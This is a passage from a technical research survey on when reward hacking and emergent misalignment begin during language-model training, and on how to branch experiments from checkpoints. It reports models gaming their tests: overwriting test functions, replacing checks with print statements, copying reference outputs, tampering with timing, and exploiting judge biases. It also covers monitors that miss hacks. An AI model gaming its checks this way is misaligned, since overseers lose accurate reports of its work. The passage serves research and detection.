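- **Prompt.** They can reword the instructions and see whether the jump stays at the same step.
- **Mechanism.** They can look for an internal change at that step and, as Baherwani and colleagues did, transplant it into an earlier checkpoint.

Repeating the run with different seeds matters as much as any of these. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition with many seeds, then tested them on longer sums than they had seen. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The split remained under a continuous measure of error, so thresholds alone didn't create it. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. The survey *Emergent Abilities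 in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not all.

Averaging such runs can produce an onset that describes none of them. Suppose half the runs jump from no hacking to 65% at step 100, and the other half do so at step 200. The average rises to 32.5% at step 100 and to 65% at step 200, so it passes 25% at the first step and 50% at the second. This suggests a slow transition, although every run passed both thresholds at once. Beigi and colleagues' onset at step 164 comes from an average over runs, so it is better read as typical timing than as the step at which a single event occurred. Reporting a separate onset for each run, along with the spread, avoids the problem.

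### Planting a flaw on purpose

An onset is harder still to date when the reward comes from an AI judge that grades open-ended answers against written criteria. The judge may have several unknown biases, and there is usually no true score to compare with. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting a bias themselves, in an environment they call CHERRL.

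One judge grades the answer against the criteria. Another checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature, such as praise for itself, and adds 0.5 to the score if it does. The model trains on the total, while the researchers use the first judge's grade as their reference for quality. They tried four such biases with a 4-billion-parameter model on each of two datasets, one of general instructions and one of health questions. In two of the eight runs, the model never exploited the bias.

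For the other six, Wang and colleagues set the onset at the first step where two signals had both passed their thresholds: the average gap between the total score and the reference grade, and the share of top-scoring answers that showed the planted feature. They repeated the calculation with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

| Dataset | Planted bias in favour of | Most common onset | Range over 12 pairs |
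|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 68–79 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 |
| Instructions | A three-part format | 301 | 301–443 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

The exact threshold hardly matters in most of these runs, but in the format run it moves the onset by up to 142 steps, because the format was hard for the model to produce and the model adopted it slowly. Researchers who plant a bias know exactly what to look for, but they still don't have a true starting date. Wang and colleagues describe their dates as operational references and warn against treating them as absolute truth. Their second signal is also skewed, because the 0.5 bonus helps answers with the planted feature get into the top-scoring group.

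The runs suggest one reason some onsets come so late. Over the first 60 steps, self-praise was more common in poor answers than in good ones, so training for quality discouraged it. Training for quality did not discourage the favoured words and warm phrases in this way, and the model exploited them much sooner. With only six runs, this pattern is plausible but not established.

Wang and colleagues also used the runs to test automatic detectors, which saw the training answers and total scores but not the reference grades. The best detector, an AI agent that could compare different steps and write its own analyses, dated the start of hacking with an average error of 20 steps. For the format run, however, general-purpose coding agents gave dates from step 121 to step 437. Simpler monitors that judged one step at a time found no hacking in three of the six runs. Such monitors can miss a hack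 like a warm closing phrase, which looks suspicious only once it has spread through all the answers.

### A run with two beginnings

All these rules assume that a misbehaviour starts only once. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found runs in which it started, faded and came back. They trained two small models on medium and hard programming problems. The models could overwrite the function that tested their code, though the prompt didn't tell them to.

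In roughly the first 10 steps, a large fraction of the answers replaced the test function. Most of these attempts failed because the model's own code could not pass the checks in the new tests. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. They then returned to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with print statements that could not fail. Successful hacking dominated the rest of training. Both models showed this pattern with all five seeds.

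Whether and when the models went back to hacking depended on how much reward they could earn from honest work. Given easier problems, one model kept solving them and never returned to hacking, while the other, which solved fewer, did return. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training step, and the lower they set the limit, the sooner successful hacking took over.

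A rebounding run like this has at least two candidate onsets. A detector that counts attempts, like Deng and colleagues', would probably find many cases at the first step, while one that counts only hacks that work, like Beigi and colleagues', would find few until about step 25. Requiring two high readings in a row would not decide between them, because the early phase lasts for ten steps. A search that assumes a behaviour stays once it has appeared would not decide between them either, and could miss the early attempts entirely. Baherwani and colleagues used such a search to save time, after checking that the assumption held for their tasks.

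The right date depends partly on what the early attempts were. Wu and Tang call them failed hacking, but a model that writes real checks and then fails them may only be supplying tests with its code, as programmers normally do. On that reading, cheating begins with the print statements, and the early phase merely gives the model practice at replacing the function. An experiment on how the model discovers the exploit would need snapshots from the first steps, while one on how reward entrenches it could start near step 25.

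### Runs with no usable onset

In other runs the behaviour is present before reinforcement learning begins. For example, the fine-tuning data for Khalifa and colleagues' models included a small number of hacks, and reinforcement learning later made hacking common in two of the models. A 50% threshold would still give a date for those runs, but it would mark when an existing behaviour became dominant. To study where the behaviour came from, researchers would need snapshots from fine-tuning.

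Measuring the rate of misbehaviour before the first training step shows which kind of run it is. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each problem in their main environment before any reinforcement learning. If none of the 1,024 answers to a problem is a hack, the starting rate on that problem is probably below 0.3%.

A capable model may also work out a hack on the spot. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 essay, collects cases in which models reasoned about how a task would be scored and then exploited the scoring. In one case, from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, OpenAI's model o3 had to make a piece of code run faster. It immediately wrote a program that copied the reference solution's output, and in a code comment it called this a "cheating route". The program crashed, the model fixed it on the next try,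 and it later tampered with the time measurements as well. The model developed the whole hack within a single attempt, with no change to its weights, so there may be no training step at which it learned that particular trick.

There may still be an onset for the general tendency. The essay suggests that reinforcement learning teaches models to persist, to try unlikely solutions and perhaps to think about how they are evaluated. This is a hypothesis, since the essay deals mostly with finished models and has no training curves. To test it, researchers would need to give a series of checkpoints new tasks with loopholes they had not met in training, and to use large samples. METR found that o3 tried to hack in only 1–2% of its attempts across two sets of tasks. At a rate of 1%, each checkpoint would need about 300 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one attempted hack.

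## What changes in the model before the misbehaviour becomes visible?

A precursor is a measurable change in the model that comes before the visible misbehaviour. Developers could use a reliable one as an early warning, and researchers could use it to decide how far back to look for a cause. But a change that comes first isn't necessarily the cause. It may be another effect of the same training, or even a result of the misbehaviour while it is still too rare to notice.

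### What a coding model learned about its tests

Beigi and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They suspected that a model trained on a flawed score gradually learns about the score as well as the task. They call this ability PRIME, after the title of their paper, and divide it into three parts: judging whether a program solves the problem, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and finding a way to get a bad program accepted.

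They trained seven open models from three families on about 3,200 of the programming-contest problems described earlier. Besides using the always-equal object, a program could exploit the flawed tests by shutting down the test process early or by supplying a settings file that the testing tool would load as its own. The models saw only the problems, with no mention of the flaws. The timings below come from the 14-billion-parameter model.

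The researchers measured each part of the ability in three ways. In the simplest, two AI judges read the reasoning the model wrote during training and scored the evidence for each part from 0 to 5.

They also questioned the model directly, showing every checkpoint the same problems with the same finished programs, some honest and some hacks. They asked whether the program was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether there was a concrete way it could pass the tests while failing the task. The AI judges scored these answers on the same scale and agreed with human checkers about 92% of the time.

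The third measure used activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. For each part of the ability, the researchers took the questions the model answered well at step 200 and averaged its activations from just before each answer. They then subtracted the same average for the questions it answered badly. The difference is a direction in activation space, and they measured how far the activations of earlier checkpoints pointed along it.

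| Part of the ability | Step at which it appeared in activations | Step at which it appeared in answers to direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting what the tests accept | 43 | 47 |
| Reasoning about exploits | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking began near step 164, about 60 steps after the last of these changes.

For the first row, the judges scored how clear and specific the model's verdict was, and they had no test results to check it against. Step 27 is therefore when the model began to give definite verdicts. These were often wrong when the program was a hack, and at step 40 the model's reasoning still treated most hacks as correct solutions.

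Nearly a third (32.7%) of the exploit mechanisms that the model could explain when asked directly were missing from its reasoning during training, so anyone who monitors a training run by reading that reasoning could miss this knowledge. However, the questions mention limited tests and the possibility of passing them dishonestly, so they may prompt ideas that played no part when the model was solving the problem. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model was hiding anything.

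### Forecasts for models that still look clean

Beigi and colleagues combined the answers to the direct questions into one score, the share of a fixed set of hacks on which the model scored at least 4 for all three parts. This score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. They then grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by combined score and current hack rate. The table gives each group's hack rate 20 steps later.

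| Combined score now | Hack rate now below 5% | Hack rate now 5–15% | Hack rate now 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

A model that had a high score but hacked in fewer than 5% of its answers would typically hack in 37% of them 20 steps later. The forecast was lower for a model that already hacked in 15–30% of its answers but had a low score. Someone deciding whether to let a run continue would therefore learn much more from the score and the hack rate together than from the hack rate alone.

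However, the table controls for the current hack rate but not for the training step. The score and the hack rate both rise during training, so the high-scoring checkpoints are probably later ones, closer to when hacking would have increased sharply anyway. A stricter test would compare checkpoints from the same step of different runs, or use a training set-up in which hacking starts much earlier or later.

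Across checkpoints, the combined score accounted for 77% of the variation in misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding, and it rose about 45 steps before those answers became more common. That makes it a promising early warning sign of broad misalignment, but the same problem applies here, because two quantities that both rise over a run can correlate strongly without either affecting the other.

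### Does the ability cause the hacking?

To test whether the three directions help cause hacking, Beigi and colleagues removed them from the model's activations. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions or a direction associated with success at coding. Adding the three directions increased hacking. When no tests were involved, removing them lowered the model's coding accuracy only from 61% to 59%, whereas removing the coding-success direction lowered it to 44%.

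As side effects of the intervention, ordinary failures became more common and the model wrote fewer programs that partly solve the problem and pass the flawed tests. The researchers therefore don't present it as a remedy without drawbacks. The directions seem to support a general ability to write programs that pass the tests, including by hacking.

The 26-point fall in the hack rate shows that hacking depends on these directions in a model that already hacks. It doesn't show that the earlier rise of the ability caused the hacking to start. To test that, researchers would have to suppress the directions from about step 20, continue training, and see whether hacking started later than in an unchanged run.

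Some of the causation may also run the other way, from hacking to exploit reasoning. The steps in the first table come before *sustained* hacking, but not necessarily before the first hack. In one example from Beigi and colleagues, the model was already using the always-equal trick at step 40, about 60 steps before exploit reasoning passed its threshold. A few accidental hacks may earn reward and so teach the model to recognise the loophole, and the resulting exploit reasoning may then make hacking more common.

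A model with the ability also doesn't always use it fully. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had the highest combined score of the models compared, 0.82, but hacked in only 48% of its answers. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 and hacked in 65%. When the researchers later switched that model to the true reward, its hacking almost stopped while its score barely changed. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.10 and hacked in 8% of its answers. This pattern is consistent with the ability being necessary but not sufficient for frequent hacking, though a handful of models can't establish that.

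### Predicting the onset from behaviour alone

Deng and colleagues predicted when hacking would take over without looking inside the model at all. Their simulator, SimHack, keeps three probabilities for every training problem: that the model will solve it, that it will hack, and that it will do anything else. The starting values come from sampling the model's answers before reinforcement learning begins. Each simulated training step then goes as follows:

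1. SimHack picks the problems that the planned run would use at that step, and draws rollouts according to their current probabilities.
2. It gives each rollout a credit: its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation. The real training algorithm, GRPO, works in the same way.
3. It uses the credited rollouts to shift the probabilities for all the problems, including those not in the batch.

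For the shift, SimHack works with two log-ratios per problem, ln(*p*_correct/*p*_other) and ln(*p*_hack/*p*_other). It adds an offset Δ to each, which starts at zero. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over recent steps, the update is

Δ_new = Δ + *η*(*A*Δ + *b*).

Here *η* follows the learning rate, which sets the size of the real training steps. *A* strengthens or weakens the shift that has already built up, and *b* adds a new one. *A* and *b* both depend on the rollouts in the batch, and SimHack learns this dependence from real runs.

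Suppose the model initially solves a problem 39% of the time, hacks 1% and fails in some other way 60%. An offset of 3 for hacking multiplies its weight by e³, or about 20. Once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the model solves the problem 33% of the time, hacks 17% and fails in some other way 50%.

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from their collection of 325 runs. They then used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes (combinations of settings such as the learning rate and the order of the problems). The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. By comparison, when they used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median onset of five others, they were off by 23.5%. SimHack also ranked the recipes from early to late onset more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85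 against 0.67 (1 would be a perfect ranking).

These figures are impressive, but they slightly overstate SimHack's accuracy. One recipe had zero error under both methods, probably because its runs seldom reached the threshold, and runs that don't reach it are assigned the last training step as their onset. Over the other seven recipes, SimHack's average error is 12.9%. All the target runs also used problems from the same pool as the runs SimHack had learned from, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work on new tasks or loopholes.

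### How much the starting rate matters

Deng and colleagues found that they couldn't predict the onset from how often a model hacked before training, since a model that hacked more at the start could take considerably longer to reach the threshold. Changing the learning rate, the number of rollouts or the order of the problems also moved the onset, even with the same starting model. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average with four orderings that the researchers designed and chose using SimHack than with four ordinary orderings. Putting easy problems first made hacking begin earlier than many alternative orderings did. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems are left for the end, when there are few correct answers to compete with the hacks.

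A smaller experiment, Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), seems to contradict them. The company, whose name is unrelated to PRIME, asked a 1-billion-parameter model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a chosen word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories at the start and reached half of them in 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached only 47.7% after 100 steps. Rarer words spread more slowly, but even the rarest spread, so Prime Intellect concluded that no starting rate above zero is safe.

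The two results are consistent because the forest experiment varied only the word. When Prime Intellect kept one secret word, "silver", and changed how it scored the official writing task, the time for hacking to reach half of the answers ranged from 38 to 77 steps. Hacking rose fastest when the official task was nearly impossible to satisfy and slowest when the model could make steady progress on it. The starting rate therefore helps predict the onset when everything else stays fixed, but it can mislead when the training set-up changes.

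Prime Intellect also found that the variance of the secret reward peaked within two steps of the take-off. This peak can't serve as an early warning. If a share *p* of the answers earns an all-or-nothing reward, the variance is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so it is largest at *p* = 0.5, and the company defined the take-off as the point where the rate passes 50%.

SimHack's state contains no knowledge of tests or exploits, yet a small probability of hacking and rules for how reward changes it were enough to predict much of the timing. The abilities that Beigi and colleagues measured may still play a causal role, since SimHack learns its rules from runs in which such abilities may have been developing. But an ability can rise before the onset without explaining when the onset comes.

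### Estimating hacks that are too rare to count

If a low probability of hacking is itself the precursor, researchers would like to measure it while hacks are still too rare to show up in ordinary samples. EleutherAI tried to do this with its correction for prompted hacks, mentioned earlier, which uses importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events.

The researchers trained a copy of their model on hacks and had it write reasoning, which tended to lead towards hacks. They took the first few words of that reasoning, had the original model continue from them, and checked whether it hacked. They counted each hack as *p*/*q*, where *p* is the original model's probability of writing those opening words itself and *q* is the copy's. If the copy writes an opening once in 100 attempts and the original would write it once in 100,000, a hack that follows counts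 as a thousandth of a hack.

They compared the estimates with rates that they measured by brute force, over about 20,000 ordinary attempts in total.

| Checkpoint | Measured hack rate | Estimated hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 44% | 110% |

At the first three of these checkpoints, the estimates were about 60 to 100,000 times too low. They reached the right order of magnitude only once hacking had become easy to see without them, and even then one estimate exceeded 100%, an impossible rate. The measured rate at checkpoint 1 is also uncertain, because it is based on two hacks in about 10,000 attempts.

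EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind ordinary hacks for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". It found none in 62.5% of the hacks at checkpoint 15, compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. Most of the early hacks looked accidental, with the model reasoning innocently and happening to write a program that exploited the flaw. The copy's openings failed at that stage because they steered towards deliberate hacking. These findings support the suggestion that the first hacks can come before any reasoning about exploits, although EleutherAI trained its model by fine-tuning on examples of hacks, and the result may differ under reinforcement learning.

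The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The slope over the first three checkpoints alone perfectly separated the cases in which a type of hack would later exceed 10% from those in which it would not. The slope over the first two separated them well but not perfectly. But there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negative ones came from models that had never trained on hacks. EleutherAI says that separating these cases is much easier than predicting what will happen in a single reinforcement learning run. A rising estimate may be a good reason to look more closely at a run, but a low one does not show that the run is safe.

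### Invented facts before malicious answers

In emergent misalignment, by contrast, precursors develop while fine-tuning supplies bad examples from the first step. *Emergent Misalignment*, the study of invented facts mentioned earlier, compared six fine-tuning runs on medical or mathematical data that was clean, mildly flawed or strongly flawed. The researchers saved a checkpoint every two steps, and an AI judge scored each one from 0 to 100 for hallucination (inventing facts) and for malice.

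With flawed medical data, the hallucination score rose sharply from step 2 and peaked at about 95. The malice score rose more slowly, to a peak of about 40. The researchers recommend using hallucination as an alarm and report that it leads malice by 18 to 22 checkpoints. That lead can't be the gap between the two onsets, because they date the onset of malice to steps 14–16, which is only the seventh or eighth checkpoint, so hallucination began to rise at most seven checkpoints earlier. The longer lead must refer to some later feature of the curves. The alarm may give about a dozen training steps of warning.

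Hallucination is also a weak candidate for a cause of malice. Flawed medical answers probably teach a model directly to state things that are untrue, while malice on other subjects requires it to generalise further from the same data. Hallucination could therefore appear before malice without causing it. In the mathematical runs, hallucination scores rose above 60 without malice following, so hallucination is not enough by itself. The researchers tested no interventions. A useful test would be to add data early in the medical run that suppresses invented facts, and see whether malice still appears.

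Measurements inside the model have not given much more warning. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fixed seven internal directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, before fine-tuning four models. Every ten steps, they measured how far each model's average activations had moved along these directions. From these movements, they could tell with 98.1% accuracy whether a checkpoint gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time.

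But the internal signal usually appeared at the same time as the behaviour. In 24 runs that became misaligned, the signal crossed the alarm level before the behaviour did in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. An internal shift also doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. When Nghiem and colleagues trained models on harmless advice about extreme sports, two of the four shifted internally about 65–72% as far as they did when trained on dangerous advice. The monitor takes little compute and can help decide which checkpoints to test more thoroughly, but its designers say it doesn't identify a cause.

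Turner and colleagues had earlier reported that the weights learned in fine-tuning suddenly change direction around the time misalignment appears. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same change while training a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. Their measure of the change spiked near step 200, but the spike didn't coincide with a change in misaligned answers. When they went on to train the same model on safe advice and then on risky advice again, the measure rose and fell throughout, whether misalignment was increasing or decreasing.

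### How early a snapshot has to be

By the time hacking was visible in Beigi and colleagues' model, all three parts of the ability were already present. Every branch from a snapshot at step 164, including the control, would inherit them. Such branches can show what makes hacking spread or recede after that step, but not why the model came to understand the loophole.

For that question, the snapshot should come from before step 96, when exploit reasoning first appeared in the activations. Researchers would need a snapshot from before step 43 to study how the model began to predict what the tests accept, and one from before step 40 to study the first hacks. The latter should possibly come from well before step 40, since the published example from that step may not be the first hack. In fine-tuning, the whole sequence can finish much sooner. A team that saved its first snapshot at step 50 of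 the medical run would have missed the onset of both hallucination and malice.

Researchers usually learn when these changes happened only after the run has finished, and the timing can vary from one seed to the next. They can deal with this by saving snapshots regularly from the first step and measuring both the precursors and the behaviour in each run.

Starting from an earlier checkpoint also has drawbacks. In EleutherAI's experiment, a researcher starting from the first checkpoint would have had only two hacks to examine. A branch from step 20 of Beigi and colleagues' run would need about 140 more steps to reach the onset, which gives it more time to diverge from its control by chance. Comparisons starting that early will probably need more repeats with different seeds.

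## How is an experiment branched from a saved snapshot?

The control and intervention branches of an experiment start from the same snapshot, so nothing in the model's earlier training can explain a difference between them. Chance still can, and most of the procedure is there to separate the effect of the change from the effects of chance:

1. Choose the snapshots by a rule fixed in advance. One rule would be to take the snapshot from the step where the hack rate first reaches 25%, the one from 30 steps earlier and the one from 90 steps later.
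2. Restore the whole training state from each snapshot, and check that the restored run continues exactly as it should.
3. Run a control branch and an intervention branch on the same tasks, in the same order and with the same random numbers.
4. Repeat the pair with new random numbers, and repeat the whole experiment on other trunk runs.
5. Compare the branches after a number of steps that is also fixed in advance.

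Researchers who choose the snapshots or the end point after seeing the results can easily pick the ones that favour their hypothesis, even without meaning to.

### Where the technique comes from

The technique comes from research on how much chance affects what a neural network learns. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers for a certain number of steps, made two copies of each and trained both copies to the end. The two training runs differed only in the random order of the images and the random alterations made to them.

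To compare the two trained copies, the researchers built networks whose weights lay on the straight line between them, α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂, for 30 values of α. If the error of these in-between networks rose less than 2 percentage points above the average error of the two copies, they concluded that both copies had reached the same region of good solutions. When they made the copies before any training, all but the smallest network failed this test, and some in-between networks did no better than guessing. Copies of ResNet-20 passed if they separated at step 2,000 of 63,000 or later, and copies of the larger ResNet-50 passed if they separated after about 20% of training.

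Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. The researchers repeated the experiment on two networks, training every pair of copies for the full number of steps and restarting the learning-rate schedule each time. The results were indistinguishable from the first ones. Comparisons of early and late branches need a similar check, because starting later usually changes other things besides the model's state.

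In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed the chance differences between the copies by training both on the same images in the same order. The copies differed only because the researchers slightly altered the weights of one. At the very start of training, altering a single weight was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. The same small alterations had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only very large ones mattered.

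This matters for onset experiments because every intervention also disturbs the weights. If a run is very sensitive when it branches, the two branches may end up with different hack rates even if the intervention did nothing specific to hacking. Models that have trained on a lot of text are generally much less sensitive, but Kwok and colleagues found exceptions. They fine-tuned versions of BERT with 20,000, 200,000 or 2,000,000 steps of initial training, and on two of five tasks the version with the most training was the most sensitive. Researchers therefore need to measure the noise at each stage rather than assume it is lower for branches from later snapshots.

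Neither experiment measured misbehaviour. Two networks in the same region of good solutions can still answer particular questions differently, so passing the straight-line test would not guarantee similar hack rates.

### A carefully controlled example

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) is the most careful recent example. It tests whether a snapshot responds to an intervention in a way characteristic of that snapshot. The model is a very small one-layer transformer that learns addition modulo 97, much like the grokking networks described earlier. The intervention triples the weight decay for 200 steps and then returns it to its original value.

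Truong chose the snapshots by a rule fixed before training the 20 runs that provided the main result. A scan of each run recorded the overall size of the weights and the training loss every 100 steps. Truong divided each quantity into three bands, which gave a grid of nine cells, and took from each run the point nearest the centre of each cell it passed through. Only points from before the run first reached 95% test accuracy were eligible, and the choice did not depend on how a snapshot would respond. Six cells had enough runs to be usable, and together they contained 114 snapshots.

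The scan saved no snapshots, so Truong trained each run a second time from the same seed and saved the state only at the chosen steps, stopping if the weights didn't match the record from the scan. This is useful when the right moment for a snapshot becomes clear only afterwards, but it requires exact reproducibility and a second run.

Truong then trained three pairs of branches from each snapshot. The control and the intervention in a pair used the same batches, but the batches differed between pairs. Before measuring anything, Truong ran the control branch twice from each of three snapshots and required every weight, optimiser value and raw output to match to the last bit. Comparing only accuracy could have missed differences, because two runs that have drifted apart can still round to the same accuracy. Truong also confirmed that no branch shared computer memory with its snapshot. If one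 did, training it could silently alter the snapshot from which the next branch starts.

Truong compared each pair by loss on held-out sums rather than accuracy, because loss still varies when accuracy is stuck near 0% or 100%. After 500 steps, 61% of the snapshots had led to accuracy below 1%, and 14% to accuracy above 99%, so for most pairs the difference in accuracy would have been zero whether or not the extra weight decay had done anything. A hack rate has the same weakness near 0% and 100%, which is another reason to track the probability of a fixed set of hacking answers alongside it.

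### How much of the response belongs to the snapshot

For each pair of branches, the response is

*D* = log₁₀(test loss with the intervention) − log₁₀(test loss of the control).

A response of 0.3 means that the intervention doubled the loss. Responses vary between snapshots, but they also vary between repeated pairs from the same snapshot, because the repeats use different batches. Truong compares these two kinds of variation with the ratio

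ρ_state = σ²_snapshot / (σ²_snapshot + σ²_continuation).

Here σ²_snapshot is the variance between snapshots, after removing differences that belong to a whole run or to a cell of the grid. σ²_continuation is the variance between repeats from one snapshot. A ratio near 1 means repeats from one snapshot differ much less than the snapshots do. A ratio of 0 means the snapshots differ only by chance.

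At 500 steps, the two variances were 0.1334 and 0.00945, giving a ratio of 0.934 (95% confidence interval about 0.89 to 0.97). Based on the square roots of these variances, the effect on the loss typically varied by a factor of about 2.3 between snapshots but only 1.25 between repeats.

The ratio fell to 0.594 at 1,000 steps and 0.531 at 2,000. The differences between snapshots grew, but the differences between repeats grew much faster. Averaging *n* repeats raises the ratio from ρ to *n*ρ/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). At 2,000 steps, three repeats would raise it to about 0.77, and about a dozen would bring it back to 0.93. A short horizon therefore gives much clearer results for the same amount of training, but it may miss effects that develop slowly or soon fade.

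The ratio ρ_state helps show whether an intervention's effect differs between snapshots by more than chance would explain, not how large or reliable its average effect is. If an intervention exactly halved the loss from every snapshot, its effect would be perfectly reliable, but ρ_state would be 0 because the effect would not differ between snapshots. Comparing early and late snapshots therefore requires the average effect at each stage as well as a measure like ρ_state.

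Truong also tried to find snapshots in different runs that would respond alike. Adding 15 measurements of the network's weights, activations and optimiser to the usual ones, such as loss, seemed to improve the matching by 16.1%, but the improvement was at least as large in 30% of placebo tests, which reassigned the extra measurements between runs. Two snapshots that look alike may therefore respond differently, which is a reason to compare early and late snapshots from the same trunk run wherever possible, rather than from different runs.

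These numbers come from one task, one tiny network and one intervention, and Truong notes that grokking may be unusually orderly. They therefore don't indicate how noisy a hacking experiment would be, but the checks apply to training runs of any size.

### Restoring a language model exactly

A snapshot has to record the optimiser state, the random-number state, the position in the data and the position in the learning-rate schedule. AReaL, a system for reinforcement learning with language models, saves all of these together, but other software may save some of them only on request. In the library verl, for example, users have to include the optimiser and the random-number state as separate items in a list of what to save, according to verl's *Using Checkpoints to Support Fault Tolerance Training*.

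A missing optimiser state is easy to overlook because training still runs without it. Adam, a common optimiser, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. The gradient shows which way to move a weight and how strongly the result depends on it. After a reset, both averages contain a single batch, so the ratio is 1 or −1 for nearly every weight, and the first step moves each weight by the full learning rate. Steps in an ongoing run are usually much smaller, because gradients that point in different directions from batch to batch partly cancel in the first average. Resetting both branches in the same way keeps the comparison between them fair, but the larger first step may affect an early snapshot more than a late one.

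Even a perfect snapshot with identical random numbers doesn't guarantee identical branches. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains why for SGLang, a program that generates language models' answers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the final digits. That order depends on how many requests the program processes together. A tiny difference can change one token, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. In 50 trials of a single prompt, the ordinary version produced three or four different outputs, depending on which component did the calculation, while the deterministic version produced only one.

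With further changes to the training software, LMSYS got identical curves from two independent reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, though generating answers took about 34% longer on average. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, describes a similar mode for the verl library that typically slows training by 10–30%. The mode works only when the model answers in a single turn. If the model calls external tools between turns, their response times vary slightly between runs, which changes the order in which requests arrive. Exact branching is therefore practical for a programming puzzle but not yet, with verl, for an agent working through a long task.

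When a run can't be reproduced exactly, researchers can run two control branches from each snapshot. The difference between the two controls shows how far branches drift apart without any intervention.

Shared random numbers make the results of the two branches in a pair vary together, which reduces the noise in the difference between them. If each branch's result has variance σ² and the results have correlation *r*, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − *r*). A correlation of 0.8 reduces this variance to a fifth of its value for uncorrelated branches. In reinforcement learning the benefit probably fades with time. At the first step both branches produce the same rollouts and only the rewards differ. After that their weights differ slightly, so more and more of their rollouts differ too.

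### What can distort an early and late comparison

Deng and colleagues found that chance alone can move the onset, so the same step number can correspond to different stages in different runs. A snapshot at step 90 might come before the onset in one run and well after it in another. Researchers can avoid this problem by saving snapshots regularly and choosing among them by hack rate. This creates a smaller problem, because when a snapshot is chosen for having just crossed a threshold, its measured rate is often partly due to luck. Researchers should therefore measure its starting rate again with fresh answers.

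Early and late branches also start from different hack rates, which makes it hard to say which correction worked better. Suppose a correction takes an early model from 20% to 5% and a late one from 80% to 46%. The late correction achieved more in percentage points (34 against 15), but the early one achieved more as a proportion of the starting rate (75% against 43%). They did about equally well in terms of odds, since each divided the odds of hacking by about 4.7. The researchers have to choose the scale before they see the results, and should report the raw rates whichever scale they choose.

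A model that hacks more also receives more correction. In a batch of 256 rollouts, a penalty for hacking would apply to about five rollouts if the hack rate is 2%, and to about 205 if it is 80%. Applying the same penalty for the same number of steps can therefore produce very different amounts of corrective training.

A learning-rate schedule can by itself create a difference between early and late branches. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over 200 steps, it averages 57.5% of its peak during the 50 steps after step 60, but only 12.5% during the 50 steps after step 150. A model branched at step 150 would therefore change more slowly under any treatment, and its misbehaviour would look harder to change. One solution is to keep the learning rate constant throughout the trunk run. Another is to restart the schedule in every branch, as Frankle and colleagues did in their check, but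 the sudden increase in the learning rate would itself disturb a late model.

If a trunk run goes through its problems in order, a late branch also trains on different problems from an early one, and the later problems may be harder or contain easier loopholes. To avoid this, researchers can reserve a block of problems that the trunk run never uses and give it to every branch in the same order.

Branches from one trunk run are not independent, because they all inherit that run's peculiarities, such as the particular hack that emerged. If the results of such branches have a correlation of *r*, then *k* trunk runs with *m* pairs of branches each contain as much information as *km*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent pairs. With a correlation of 0.5, fifty pairs split evenly across five trunk runs contain as much information as about nine independent pairs. Truong counted even two complete runs as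 one unit when they shared a seed and differed only in weight decay.

### Four outcomes to measure

You can rarely tell from a single number whether a correction has worked. The four outcomes below measure different things, and each can be misleading in a different way.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at a fixed horizon | Share of answers that hack a set number of steps after branching | The rate may still be rising or falling |
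| Steps needed to undo the behaviour | First step at which the rate drops below a stated level at two evaluations in a row | A late model has further to fall, and some branches never get there |
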